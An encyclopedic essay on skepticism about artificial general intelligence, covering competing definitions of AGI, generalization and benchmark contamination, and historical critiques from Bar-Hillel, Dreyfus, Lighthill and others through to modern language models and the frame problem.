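# Skepticism about artificial general intelligence: the case that AI progress will stay domain-specific

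## What skeptics of general AI claim

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means a machine with the breadth and flexibility of human intelligence. Narrow AI performs well only in one domain or a fixed set of domains. A domain is a family of tasks that draw on the same knowledge and skills, such as chess, coding or driving. Skeptics expect AI to keep improving at particular kinds of task, but they doubt that this improvement will produce a general intelligence any time soon, and some think nothing could.

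The goal of building general AI is older than the term "artificial general intelligence" (AGI). According to *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), Mark Gubrud first used the term in a 1997 paper, and Shane Legg independently came up with it in 2001 for a book by Ben Goertzel. At the time, only a small group of researchers used it, and most of the field ignored them. Companies now use it to launch products. On September 3, 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, a large language model (a neural network trained to predict text and then trained further to answer, reason and act). The company's president, Greg Brockman, said, "Welcome to the AGI era." Days earlier, according to Hindustan Times' *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had reportedly called AGI "a very poorly defined term".

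### Three ways to define AGI

Altman has a point about the definitions, which measure different things. Most measure how much of the range of human abilities a machine covers, how much paid work it can do, or how quickly it learns something new.

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI by breadth, as an AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. The paper takes ten broad abilities from a standard psychological theory of human cognition, including reasoning, working memory and visual processing, and gives each a tenth of the total score. AGI is 100%. GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27%, and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57%. GPT-5's results were very uneven, or "jagged" in the paper's term, with full marks in mathematics and in reading and writing but zero for storing new long-term memories. Both models are now old, but the method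 still shows that, under a breadth definition, excelling at one ability cannot make up for lacking another.

Breadth definitions also differ in which human they use as the standard. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, requires a system to have all the cognitive capabilities humans have, including the ability to invent a theory like general relativity and to found a new genre of art. No single person has ever met this standard. Marcus quotes and shares the definition in *Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis*.

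OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...". This sounds easier to check, since one can look at jobs, though much depends on whether "most" work includes plumbing and nursing. A cruder version appears in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025), which cites reporting that OpenAI and Microsoft had agreed to count AGI as achieved only once OpenAI's systems could generate at least $100 billion in profits.

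In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet argues that intelligence is how efficiently a system acquires new skills. He considers skill at a task poor evidence of intelligence, because developers can produce almost any level of skill with enough training data or built-in knowledge. In his example, a person who plays chess well must have used some general ability to learn it, since nobody is born knowing the game, so we can fairly infer that the person could learn other things. The same inference fails for a chess program, because its designers did the learning. On this view, a machine could do every job in the economy and still lack general intelligence if it needed a huge amount of practice for each one.

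The same system can count as AGI under one definition and not under another. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, tested the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks against several families of definition, using evidence from 2024 and 2025. The claim held only under the definition based on task performance. It failed under the definitions based on psychological test batteries and learning efficiency, and the economic definition could not be applied without data on machines replacing labor. The individual verdicts carry little weight now, because one author did all the scoring and the systems have since improved a great deal, but the disagreement between definitions does not depend on who did the scoring or how capable the systems were.

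In a study for the research organization RAND, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) conclude that differing definitions explain some of the disagreement about AGI but leave much of it unexplained. People with similar training who look at the same data in the same organization still come to very different conclusions.

### Four claims that go by one name

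"Skepticism about AGI" covers at least four positions, which need different evidence and which people often run together.

1. *AGI is impossible.* Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, hold this, on the ground that mathematics cannot adequately model the kind of system that produces human intelligence.
2. *AGI is possible, but current methods will not reach it.* The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus is the best-known holder. Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, objects that statistical approximation is not general intelligence, however well it does on tests.
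3. *AGI is possible, but far off.* Andrew Ng, a pioneer of modern machine learning, said in February 2026 that it was decades away, according to PYMNTS's *AI Pioneer Andrew Ng Expects Decades-Long Wait For AGI*. By AGI he meant AI that can perform any intellectual task a human can.
4. *The idea is confused.* Hanna and Bender (2025), in *The Myth of AGI*, call the term a vague signifier that refers to no particular imminent technology, and say its definitions mostly suit the people who offer them.

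The claim that AGI is impossible is the most ambitious, and a new model can hardly count as evidence against it. If Landgrebe and Smith are right, better systems are only better narrow systems, and nothing short of an actual AGI would refute them. The claim that AGI is far off is much easier to challenge, because each surprising advance makes a long wait harder to defend. Some skeptics attach dates to this claim, which makes it easier to check. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks still expects no robot that seems as intelligent, attentive and faithful as a dog before 2048.

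Doubting that current methods will lead to AGI doesn't imply that AGI is far off, because somebody could find the missing method next year. Marcus doubts current methods and also expects no AGI this decade, but the second view needs an extra premise about how long the discovery will take. Skeptics should also say whether adding tools to a language model counts as a change of method, since a model that can call a calculator, run programs and search the web is already more than a text predictor.

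Hanna and Bender's complaint is hard to reconcile with the other positions, because if "AGI" has no meaning, then "AGI is impossible" is as empty as "AGI has arrived". But anyone can avoid the charge by choosing a definition and keeping to it, as Chollet and Hendrycks and colleagues do. The complaint therefore applies most strongly to people who announce AGI without defining it. Marcus raised this objection when Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, declared in September 2026 that AGI had arrived. Business Today's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* reports Marcus's objection that Huang had offered no evidence and no definitions. The AI researcher Yann LeCun makes a different charge of confusion, denying that even human intelligence is general.

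Mixing these claims leads both skeptics and their critics to make bad arguments. Evidence that today's models cannot learn on the job supports the claim about current methods, but not the claim that AGI is impossible. Critics who show that AGI is possible in principle have not shown that it is near.

### Ability and understanding

People also confuse what a machine can do with whether it is conscious. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, complains that many people who say "AGI" now mean something like "does it have a soul or is it conscious?" He was speaking to George Musser for *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, a September 2026 article in *Scientific American*.

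The definitions above concern ability. Burnell and colleagues, who divide cognition into ten faculties for testing, say they look at what a system accomplishes, not how. Google DeepMind researchers took a similar approach in their earlier "Levels of AGI" scheme. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), they focus on a system's performance and capabilities much more than on the processes behind them. So a machine could meet any of these definitions without having any experiences, and a conscious machine might still be bad at tasks such as arithmetic.

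Some skeptics make both kinds of claim. In *Why machines do not understand*, Landgrebe and Smith (2023) argue that machines will never have a will or consciousness, because mathematics cannot model those either. One can accept this argument or their case against AGI without accepting the other. The prediction that AI will stay domain-specific is about ability, so it is wrong if a machine someday does everything a person can, whether or not the machine feels anything.

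### How a model learns, with cats and dogs

Most arguments about generality depend on how a system learned and what it learned from. A simple hypothetical example, similar to one Chollet uses, can introduce the vocabulary.

Suppose some engineers want a program that sorts photos into cats and dogs. They collect 10,000 photos and label each one. The program is a neural network, a large amount of simple arithmetic with millions of adjustable numbers. These numbers start out random, so the program's first answers are random too. The engineers feed in a photo, compare the output with the label, and calculate which way to nudge each number to reduce the error slightly. They repeat this many thousands of times, without ever writing down what a cat looks like.

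By the end of training, the network gets 98% of its 10,000 photos right. It might have memorized them, so the engineers also test it on 1,000 photos they held back from the same collection, and it gets 96% of those right. Performing well on cases that were not in the training examples is called generalization.

Now suppose the photos all came from pet owners in one suburb, who tend to photograph cats on sofas and dogs on lawns. The training distribution is this mix of sofas, lawns, breeds and lighting, in these proportions. A network could do very well on it by learning to label photos with a green background as dogs. Chollet warns that training is good at finding such shortcuts. This network would label a cat on a lawn as a dog. The error comes from distribution shift, a difference between the situations a system trained on and those it encounters in use. The engineers' 1,000 held-back photos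 would not reveal the problem, because they came from the same suburb.

Landgrebe and Smith set out the general point in the notation of statistical learning theory. Training minimizes the average error on the examples at hand,

$$\text{average error} = \frac{\ell(f(x_1), y_1) + \ell(f(x_2), y_2) + \cdots + \ell(f(x_n), y_n)}{n},$$

where $f$ is the model, $x_1$ to $x_n$ are the examples (the photos), $y_1$ to $y_n$ are the right answers (their labels), and $\ell$ is the penalty for a mistake. If each mistake costs 1 and each right answer costs 0, the network's 98% score gives an average of 0.02. What the engineers want to know is the true risk $R(f)$, the expected penalty on cases the network has yet to meet. The first quantity is a good guide to the second only if old and new cases come from the same distribution. Once the distribution changes, low training error guarantees nothing. It's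 worth being careful with that last word, since a system without a guarantee may still do well. A network that had learned ears and muzzles would cope with the lawn.

Transfer is improvement in one domain that results from training in another. For example, an image-recognition network would show transfer if training on pet photos made it better at reading X-rays.

If the engineers publish their 1,000 held-back photos with a scoring rule, so that other teams can compare programs, they have made a benchmark. The field relies on benchmarks because they are easy to run and repeat. But once the photos are online, a later network may train on them, and its score then partly measures memory, a problem researchers call contamination. Landgrebe and Smith recount that in February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting results on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real programming problems, after finding that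 leading models could reproduce some of the reference solutions. They treat the episode as evidence against claims of machine ability. But OpenAI also audited 138 problems that a strong model kept failing and found that 59.4% had material flaws, such as tests that rejected correct answers, which made models look worse than they were.

A language model learns in much the same way as the photo sorter, except that its examples are stretches of text and the label is the next word. Further rounds of training then reward useful answers and finished tasks. The training distribution is also far larger, covering a large part of what people have put online, which makes the lawn problem harder to see. An engineer can check whether any cat in 10,000 photos was outdoors, but it is often unclear whether a question is new to a model trained on much of the internet.

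Chollet grades generalization by how unfamiliar the new cases are. Local generalization covers cases like sorting new photos from the same suburb. Broad generalization would mean coping with unforeseen situations across a whole activity, like a robot that can walk into any kitchen and make coffee. Extreme generalization means handling entirely new tasks that share only abstract features with earlier ones, and in 2019 he thought only living things did this. He also distinguishes situations that are new only to the system from those that are new to its developers too. If an engineer spots the lawn problem and adds 500 photos of outdoor cats, the network improves because the engineer adapted to the problem.

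### What "narrow" means now

For decades the skeptic's case was simple. Contributors to the forum LessWrong summarize the typical version as the claim that we have only narrow AI and there is no sign of progress toward general AI. Chess programs fit this claim well, since a program written to play chess could not play checkers, and somebody had to write another program for that.

That description no longer fits the leading systems. The same language model writes software, proves theorems and holds a conversation about either. In OpenAI's demonstrations, according to Hindustan Times, Astra designed a circuit board, filled out a tax return and built a 3D city scene. Calling such a model narrow because it began by learning one task, predicting the next word, confuses its training task with its range of abilities, both of which are narrow in a chess engine. Agüera y Arcas argues that text prediction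 is special because doing it well takes a great deal of knowledge about the world. He also separates generality from skill. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, and he dates the arrival of AGI to the first large language models, which were general but not very good.

Skeptics now have to say where the remaining boundary between AI and general intelligence lies, and they don't all draw it in the same place. Joscha Bach, an early AGI researcher, told Musser that a truly intelligent system should not need to consume the whole internet. Chollet makes the same complaint about efficiency, which could hold even if the finished model does everything. Even Hassabis, who now expects AGI by 2028 or 2029, names continual learning, memory and consistent reasoning as unsolved, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*. Landgrebe and Smith draw the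 boundary at open-ended environments, where they think no training distribution can ever be adequate.

Skeptics often place the limit of AI at unfamiliar problems, where results depend heavily on the details of the test. The benchmark ARC-AGI-3 puts a system into small, unfamiliar game-like worlds without instructions. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*, Astra scored 99.9% when its setup let it keep its reasoning from one move to the next, and 62.7% under the standard rules, which wipe that reasoning after every move. The organization that runs the benchmark says even the higher score doesn't prove AGI, because the benchmark's worlds are closed and rule-bound, unlike the real one. Brooks would look for the limit in an ordinary American house, with its steps and clutter. He wrote that, as of mid-2026, nobody had demonstrated,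 even in a laboratory, a robot that could find its way around almost any such home.

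## The argument that narrow successes do not add up to general intelligence

Much of the skepticism about AGI starts from the history of the field, in which each new task seemed to need a new program. As an inference, the argument goes like this:

1. AI has advanced one domain at a time.
2. Each advance depended on something special to its domain, such as a chess player's knowledge of what a good position looks like.
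3. Future advances will be of the same kind.
4. So more of them will give us more narrow systems, and never a general intelligence.

That AI has advanced one domain at a time proves little by itself. A child learns to read before learning algebra, and nobody concludes that the child lacks general intelligence. The skeptics' argument depends on whether each advance needed methods or knowledge specific to its domain. If so, success at chess does not help a researcher working on translation. But if one method produced many of the advances, the same history looks like a general method being applied to one domain after another. To predict that progress will stay domain-specific, skeptics also need a reason to think that domain-specific methods or knowledge are unavoidable, not just that people have used them so far.

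Whether many narrow systems, with a mechanism to choose among them, would amount to a general one depends on the definition of AGI. The collection would work only in the domains someone had thought to include, so it could meet a definition based on paid work and still fail Chollet's, which is based on learning new things.

### The first-step fallacy

Machine translation gave skeptics their first good case. The logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, who had worked in the field almost alone in 1952, reviewed it in *The Present Status of Automatic Translation of Languages* (1960). By 1958, research in the United States was costing about $1.5 million a year. Early programs turned Russian into rough English that an expert could make sense of, and many researchers concluded that a finished system was close. Bar-Hillel thought they had misread their success, because the many problems they had solved were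 the easy ones and the few that remained were very hard.

Bar-Hillel backed this up with arithmetic in an appendix, *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation* (1960). A Russian sentence of twenty words might have tens of thousands of possible English renderings, because many of the words have several translations. Suppose a program settles sixteen of the words and leaves four with three options each, or 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81 renderings. The program has eliminated more than 99% of the possibilities, but the remaining four words may be the ones that require knowing what the sentence is about. Bar-Hillel expected the last 20% of the work to take many times the effort of the first 80%, with a few percent out of reach forever.

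Bar-Hillel's example of a hard case is a story in which a boy called Little John looks for his toy box and finally finds it: "The box was in the pen." Any reader knows that this pen is a playpen, because a toy box does not fit inside a writing pen. Bar-Hillel claimed that no existing or imaginable program could work this out. He argued that a program would need a "universal encyclopedia" of facts about the world, which he considered absurd, partly because the facts people know are in a sense infinite. Someone who knows that a room has eight chairs also knows that it has fewer than nine, fewer than ten, and so on.

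In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus (1965) extended the complaint to the whole field. He saw much the same early success followed by a stall in game playing, problem solving, translation and pattern recognition. In 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, had predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. In 1960 a chess program that Simon had written with two colleagues lost in 35 moves to a ten-year-old novice. Researchers still spoke of progress, which two of them defined as movement toward the ultimate goal. Dreyfus replied that, by that definition, the first man to climb a tree could claim progress toward flight to the moon.

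Dreyfus later called this mistake the "first-step fallacy", a term he took from Bar-Hillel. The fallacy is to assume that an early success lies on a continuous path to the final goal, so that further work along the same lines must eventually reach it.

The fallacy is real, but pointing it out does not justify pessimism, because some early successes do lead to the larger goal. Dreyfus relied on the slowdown in AI research to tell the two cases apart. He thought the work would not have stalled so soon if progress toward general intelligence were continuous. Anthony Oettinger, a pioneer of machine translation, pointed out the weakness of this argument in his preface to Dreyfus's *What Computers Can't Do* (1972). Slow progress might mean an impenetrable barrier, as Dreyfus believed, or it might be normal for very hard problems.

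Dreyfus didn't think the goal was impossible either. He noted that people eventually made gold from lead, but only after they had given up alchemy and begun working on the atomic nucleus. He claimed that digital computers were the wrong tool. His reason, that human skill does not consist of following explicit steps, is a separate argument.

The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell (2021) revived the point for the era of deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers, in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*. The first of her four fallacies is the belief that narrow intelligence lies on a continuum with general intelligence. She cites the chess computer Deep Blue, IBM's question-answering system Watson and OpenAI's language model GPT-3, each of which had been hailed as a step toward something much bigger. Like Dreyfus, she thinks the obstacle is machines' lack of common sense, meaning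 the basic grasp of objects, causes and other people that infants seem to have, and the ability to apply it to new situations.

Mitchell's evidence is that deep-learning systems kept making strange errors on unfamiliar inputs, often because they had learned shortcuts. One network, for example, treated a green lawn as a sign of a dog. Such errors show that a high score can overstate a system's progress. They don't show that progress will stop, and Mitchell doesn't claim they do. She reports that researchers were still debating whether more layers and more data would be enough or whether something fundamental was missing.

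### The Lighthill report

Neither Bar-Hillel nor Dreyfus explained in general terms why a method that works in one small domain should break down in a bigger one. The applied mathematician James Lighthill did. Britain's Science Research Council was receiving more and more requests to fund AI and wanted an outsider's opinion, so Lighthill spent two months reading and talking to researchers. The result was the *Lighthill Report* (1973), which sorts AI research into three categories:

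- Category A, advanced automation, aims to replace people at specific jobs, such as reading printed characters or translating. Lighthill found respectable progress, though much less than researchers had hoped for.
- Category C uses computers to model the central nervous system. He thought that it had helped psychology in particular, and that the best of it stayed close to experimental data.
- Category B is the "bridge" between them, which he also called building robots. It covers machines and programs that imitate general human abilities, such as hand-eye coordination and common-sense problem solving, usually in a toy world of blocks on a table. He judged that it was failing.

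Lighthill reported that within each category, the general-purpose work had disappointed most. Programs succeeded when their programmers put in a great deal of detailed knowledge about one kind of problem. DENDRAL, which worked out the structure of molecules from laboratory measurements, did well because its builders had studied that problem very carefully. Chess programs played at the level of a decent English county club player, but people had supplied the formula for judging positions, and the computer contributed mainly speed. Lighthill concluded that a general-purpose program seemed "as remote as ever". He predicted that within 25 years AI would split up, with the useful parts joining engineering and biology.

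Lighthill's explanation was the combinatorial explosion. As a program gains facts, the number of ways to combine them grows far faster. Suppose a program solves problems by chaining facts together, a typical solution is a chain of five, and the program can test a million chains per second. With $n$ facts to choose from at each link, there are $n^5$ possible chains.

| Facts the program knows | Possible chains of five | Time to test them all |
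|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100,000 | a tenth of a second |
| 1,000 | 1,000,000,000,000,000 | about 32 years |
| 10,000 | 100,000,000,000,000,000,000 | about 3 million years |

Faster hardware barely helps. Because the work grows with the fifth power of the number of facts, a computer a thousand times as fast could handle only about four times as many facts in the same time ($4^5$ is about 1,000).

The program would be back to 100,000 chains if it had a hint about which ten of its 1,000 facts were worth trying at each link. AI researchers call such a hint a heuristic. Lighthill argued that in every program that worked, the hints had come from people who knew the domain. A general program is hopelessly slow without hints, but the hints that make it fast also confine it to the domain they are about. This was the best support the skeptical argument had ever had, because it gave a reason to expect that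 future successes would depend on special ingredients too.

Lighthill applied the same reasoning to the most impressive program of the day, which Terry Winograd had written as a student at MIT. It could hold a conversation in English about blocks on a table. Lighthill admired it, but noted that a large computer could barely manage a slow conversation about such a tiny world, and he expected the combinatorial explosion to defeat any attempt to widen that world.

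The report badly damaged the standing of AI in British universities and with their funders, and the damage lasted almost a decade.

### McCarthy's reply

John McCarthy, who had coined the term "artificial intelligence", thought Lighthill had missed the subject. In his *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"*, McCarthy objects that Lighthill's three categories leave out AI's main scientific aim, which is to study how problem solving works regardless of who or what is doing it. Chess, for example, seems to require looking ahead whether the player is a human or a computer. On this view, general research is the core of the field and should not be judged by what it does for factory automation or brain science. The psychologist Stuart Sutherland, whose comments appeared alongside the report, made a similar complaint and proposed that the B should stand for "basic" research.

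McCarthy also answered an example that Lighthill had used against the field. Conventional engineers, without using AI, had built an automatic landing system for aircraft that outperformed human pilots. McCarthy replied that the system relies on radio signals and a straight runway guaranteed to be clear, and that landing on an unprepared dirt strip, with potholes and possibly cows, would need AI. The example shows that ordinary engineering can beat general methods when people have prepared the environment in advance, but it does not show that general methods are useless.

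McCarthy said that AI researchers had known about the combinatorial explosion from the start, and that heuristics were meant to reduce it. This is true but only partly answers Lighthill, who knew about heuristics and objected to where they came from. McCarthy's fuller answer was that the field first had to find good ways to represent knowledge in a computer, and that machines could then begin to acquire knowledge for themselves. He admitted that people kept announcing general schemes for doing this and had been wrong, but he thought one would "most likely" work eventually.

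The evidence of the early 1970s favored Lighthill, since McCarthy could not point to a general scheme that worked. But Lighthill reported only the common view that general systems able to learn and to manage a large store of knowledge would not arrive in the 20th century, and he refused to speculate about what would happen after that. The forecast was right, but it offers little support for skepticism in 2026.

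### Larson's stronger claim

Lighthill thought that general methods had failed. The computer scientist Erik Larson went further in his 2021 book, *The Myth of Artificial Intelligence*. According to Scientific American's *Will Artificial Intelligence Ever Live Up to Its Hype?*, he thinks that doing well at narrow tasks brings general intelligence "not one step closer". His main reason, according to a review in The Wire Science, is a separate argument that general intelligence needs a kind of inference that is neither deduction nor induction. But the claim about narrow success can also be read as a claim about evidence, that no number of narrow successes should make anyone more confident that AGI is coming.

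Whether Larson is right depends on the success. An event is evidence for a theory only if it is more likely when the theory is true than when it is false. Consider the theory that AI researchers have found a method that leads to general intelligence. A chess program whose programmers built in everything they knew about chess is about equally likely whether or not the theory is true, so Larson is right that it should change nobody's mind. Now suppose that a single program learns to translate, summarize and write software without being specially designed for any of these tasks. To use invented numbers, say this has a 60% chance of happening if the theory is true and a 20% chance if it is false. Someone who gave the theory a 10% chance should then raise it to 25%. Larson's claim therefore requires every success to depend on special ingredients, as the chess program's did.

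### From expert systems to language models

For a long time, AI's successes did look narrow. The expert systems that companies invested in during the 1980s fit the skeptical argument almost perfectly. In these programs, specialists wrote down their knowledge of a field as rules. Mitchell recounts how the systems broke down in unfamiliar situations because the specialists had also been relying on common sense that nobody had thought to write down.

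AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the world's best Go players in 2016 and 2017, fits Lighthill's argument less neatly. It was plainly narrow, since it played only Go. But it learned which moves were promising, first from records of human games and then by playing against itself. These were heuristics in Lighthill's sense, but no expert had written them. DeepMind's later program AlphaZero used one learning method for Go, chess and the Japanese game shogi, although it trained a separate network for each. The only things specific to each game were its rules and a lot of practice at it.

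Progress in language processing seriously challenged the argument. Well into the 2010s, developers trained translation systems on translated sentences and review-sorting systems on labeled reviews, and the resulting systems were largely separate. In 2018, researchers at Google trained a network called BERT to predict hidden words in text from books and Wikipedia. With a little extra training for each task, BERT set records on eleven language tests. In 2020, GPT-3 could attempt a new task when given a few examples in its input, though specialized systems still outperformed it on many tasks. Its successors need only a request in plain English, and have replaced most specialized systems for translation, summarizing and answering questions.

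*Generative AI vs. AGI* (2023) offers a practical test of narrowness, which is whether someone usually has to reprogram the system when its task or context changes a little. Every AI system in practical use was narrow by that test until very recently, but a modern language model can switch from drafting a contract to writing a sonnet without being reprogrammed.

Bar-Hillel's playpen sentence is a similar case. Skeptics were right about translation for a very long time, and Macklovitch still sided with Bar-Hillel 35 years later in *The Future of MT is Now and Bar-Hillel was (almost entirely) Right* (1996). Current language models translate the sentence correctly. It is famous enough to be in their training text, but they also manage new sentences of the same kind. In effect they have the universal encyclopedia that Bar-Hillel thought absurd, and nobody had to write it. The models picked up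 the relative sizes of toy boxes and pens as a by-product of learning to predict text. Bar-Hillel also warned that smooth, grammatical translations could be wrong in places and give the reader no clue where, and chatbots still make fluent mistakes of this kind.

This history refutes the claim that every advance needs an ingredient special to its domain. It also resolves the dilemma that Lighthill drew from the combinatorial explosion. The explosion remains, as a fact of arithmetic, but a network can learn hints from data for many domains at once. Mitchell's list of false first steps is also less convincing, because GPT-3 was certainly a step toward systems with a much wider range than its own, whether or not it was a step toward AGI.

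Tax law and poetry call for such different knowledge and skills that a skeptic who calls all text one large domain is stretching the word too far. A more modest reply, which is harder to dismiss, is that language models may be broad because their training data is broad. If so, their breadth tells us little about how they would do with something that people have never written about. Developers also still give models extra training in areas they care about, such as coding and mathematics, so domain-specific work has not gone away entirely. Researchers can measure how much improvement in one domain carries over to others.

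*On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) observes that commercial AI systems beat people on particular benchmarks, yet people still treat them more often as "specialized agents" than as general ones like humans or animals. It reports that some scholars suspect benchmarks have narrowed the field by rewarding developers for predicting the test. It also notes that AI systems sometimes do better on complex problems than on simple ones, which would be unusual in a person.

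The warning against the first-step fallacy also still holds, because it was a point about logic. The success of language models doesn't guarantee that further work of the same kind will produce AGI.

### The AI effect

People who work on AI commonly object to this argument by citing the AI effect, in which a task stops counting as a sign of intelligence once a machine can do it. Many people considered chess a high point of human thought, but after Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, they dismissed it as mere calculation. If skeptics discount each task once a machine manages it, AI's successes will always be narrow by definition, and no evidence could count against the skeptics' argument.

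Skeptics answer that when people stop treating a task as a test of intelligence because a machine can do it, they may have learned something real about the task. Dreyfus discussed programs that chose investments the way bankers did. He thought these showed only that this part of banking was routine enough to write down as rules, and that people had supplied the intelligence by finding the rules and knowing when to apply them. Mitchell adds that we tend to pick the wrong tasks as tests because we judge difficulty by what is hard for us. When DeepMind's researchers called Go one of the most challenging of domains, she asked, "Challenging for whom?" Charades is much easier than Go for people, but in 2021 it was far beyond any machine.

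She also describes an opposite habit among enthusiasts, who name a test after the ability they hope it measures. When a program beats the human score on a "reading comprehension" test, journalists report that computers read better than people, though the program may only have found shortcuts in that set of questions.

Skeptics can reasonably credit programmers for what chess and banking programs do, because anyone can look inside the program and see what people put there. This argument is weaker for language models, since nobody wrote down the rules they use. A skeptic could instead credit the people who wrote the training text, but we credit students for passing exams even though they learned from books other people wrote.

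The fairest way to judge whether a skeptic has moved the goalposts is to check what test the skeptic set beforehand. The computer scientist Paul Armer had asked skeptics to name a clearly defined task that only people could do at the time but that a machine might one day manage. Dreyfus suggested everyday activities like using natural language and guessing riddles, and maintained that no digital computer would ever do them. Language models, which run on digital computers, do both. A skeptic who accepted Dreyfus's test can still argue that the models' grasp of language is shallower than it looks, but cannot now claim that conversation never required intelligence.

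## The argument that human thought cannot be explained well enough to build

Dreyfus doubted that digital computers would ever hold a conversation, because he thought nobody could write down how people do it. Many skeptics have reasoned along these lines:

1. Nobody can explain how people think, or at least not the part of thinking that makes them generally intelligent.
2. Engineers can build a machine that does something only if they can explain how to do it.
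3. So engineers cannot build a machine with general intelligence.

If "cannot be explained" means "cannot be explained at present", the conclusion holds only until psychology improves. A skeptic who thinks AGI is impossible has to show that the explanation will never be found.

Skeptics also disagree about what would count as an explanation. Dreyfus meant explicit rules. The philosopher Jerry Fodor wanted a computation that a brain could finish in time, and Landgrebe and Smith want a mathematical model that predicts what the system will do. A demanding standard makes it easier to show that nobody has explained thought, but harder to show that engineers need such an explanation.

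### Dreyfus's case against rules

RAND recruited Dreyfus through his brother Stuart, a computer specialist there, to evaluate the AI research of Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, according to Brey (2001). Dreyfus wanted to know why researchers stayed so confident when their results kept disappointing them. In 1965 he blamed an "associationist assumption". By 1972 Dreyfus had a list of four:

- *Biological:* the brain processes information in discrete steps, with something like on/off switches.
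- *Psychological:* the mind works by applying formal rules to bits of information.
- *Epistemological:* formal rules can express everything that people know.
- *Ontological:* the world consists of separate facts, which do not depend on one another or on the situation.

He treated the biological assumption as a question for neuroscience and thought the evidence was against it. A neuron either fires or doesn't, but the information may lie in how often it fires, which varies continuously.

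The epistemological assumption matters most for AI, because an engineer doesn't need people to follow rules in their heads, as long as some set of rules would produce the same behavior. Dreyfus answered with the example of a cyclist, who stays upright by riding along a series of curves whose curvature is inversely proportional to the square of the speed. This formula describes what the cyclist achieves but doesn't explain how. Dreyfus thought grammar was similar. Linguists' rules can separate well-formed sentences from bad ones, but they don't determine what anyone says, and people also understand sentences that break them. Even a computer programmed with the sizes of boxes, playpens and fountain pens, to handle Bar-Hillel's sentence about the toy box, would be stuck on "The idea is in the pen", which is clear to people discussing promising authors.

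Dreyfus's argument against the ontological assumption was that facts matter only in a context. A bettor at a racetrack usually looks at a horse's age, jockey and past results. But the race might turn on the horse's allergy to goldenrod, or on a fight the jockey has just had with the owner. A program would never finish checking every such possibility, but if it ruled them out, it would sometimes miss what decides the race. The programmer could give the computer a list of contexts, with the facts that matter in each. A knife, for example, means one thing in a kitchen and another in an operating room or a brawl. But Dreyfus argued that the computer would have to recognize the kitchen from relevant clues, and would need a wider context to know which clues were relevant, and so on without end.

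He also sorted intelligent activities into four areas and listed the kind of program that suited each. For the area that includes riddles, translation and recognizing distorted patterns, he wrote "None".

One objection is that the brain is a physical object, so a computer could in principle simulate its physics without any rules of thought. Dreyfus accepted this, though he doubted that anyone could carry out the calculation. He replied that AI researchers hoped to find the rules by which a mind handles information, not to simulate the brain's chemistry. That is a fair description of AI in 1972, but it means that his argument applies to one method of building intelligent machines and is much weaker against machines in general.

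Dreyfus still lacked a reason to think that everyday skill could not consist of unconscious rules, and in *What Computers Still Can't Do* (1992) he credits his brother with supplying one. A beginner at chess follows rules about easily identified features, such as the total value of the pieces. A more experienced player also notices features of the whole position, such as a weak king's side. Later, the player learns to choose a goal and look for what serves it, and then to see at a glance what matters. A grandmaster sees the right move immediately. Dreyfus found no reason to believe that the grandmaster still follows the beginner's rules unconsciously, just as there is no reason to believe that someone who learned to cycle with training wheels now uses invisible ones.

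This is better evidence of what expertise feels like than of what produces it. The philosopher Daniel Dennett points out in *Cognitive Wheels* that people can observe only the surface of their own thinking, so even careful introspection does not reveal how it works. Newell and Simon added that nobody had proposed any other mechanism for intelligent behavior, which was a reasonable defense until someone proposed one.

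### The frame problem

AI researchers ran into the difficulty about relevance independently. In the 1960s John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes tried to describe actions in formal logic so that a program could prove that a plan would work. To prove that one person could telephone another, they had to add an assumption that someone who owns a telephone still owns it after looking up a number. McCarthy's *The Frame Problem Today* (1987) defines the frame problem as the problem of how to avoid having to state everything an action doesn't change.

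The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* gives the example of a program with rules that painting an object changes its color and moving an object changes its position. If somebody paints a red object blue and then moves it to the garden, the program can prove that the object is in the garden, but not that it is blue, because it has no rule that moving an object leaves its color unchanged. The programmer can add that rule as a statement called a frame axiom. But most actions leave most properties unchanged, so $M$ actions and $N$ properties need almost $M \times N$ frame axioms. With 100 actions and 1,000 properties, that is nearly 100,000 statements, almost all of them too obvious for a person to think of.

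The natural remedy is a general rule that things stay as they are unless there is evidence that they changed. Classical logic cannot express this rule, because in classical logic a new premise never cancels an old conclusion. If the programmer adds that the object landed in a pot of paint, the program must withdraw its conclusion that the object's color stayed the same. Researchers therefore developed logics that allow conclusions to be withdrawn. This was hard, but according to the encyclopedia, the technical problem is now more or less solved.

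Philosophers took over the name "frame problem" for a wider problem, which Dennett introduces with three robots. The first, R1, learns that its spare battery is in a room with a time bomb. The battery and the bomb are both on a wagon, and R1 pulls the wagon out without working out that the bomb will come too. The designers build a second robot that deduces the side effects of its actions. The bomb explodes just after this robot has proved that moving the wagon won't change the color of the walls. The third robot can label each implication as relevant or irrelevant, but the bomb goes off while it sits outside the room, adding thousands of items to its list of things to ignore.

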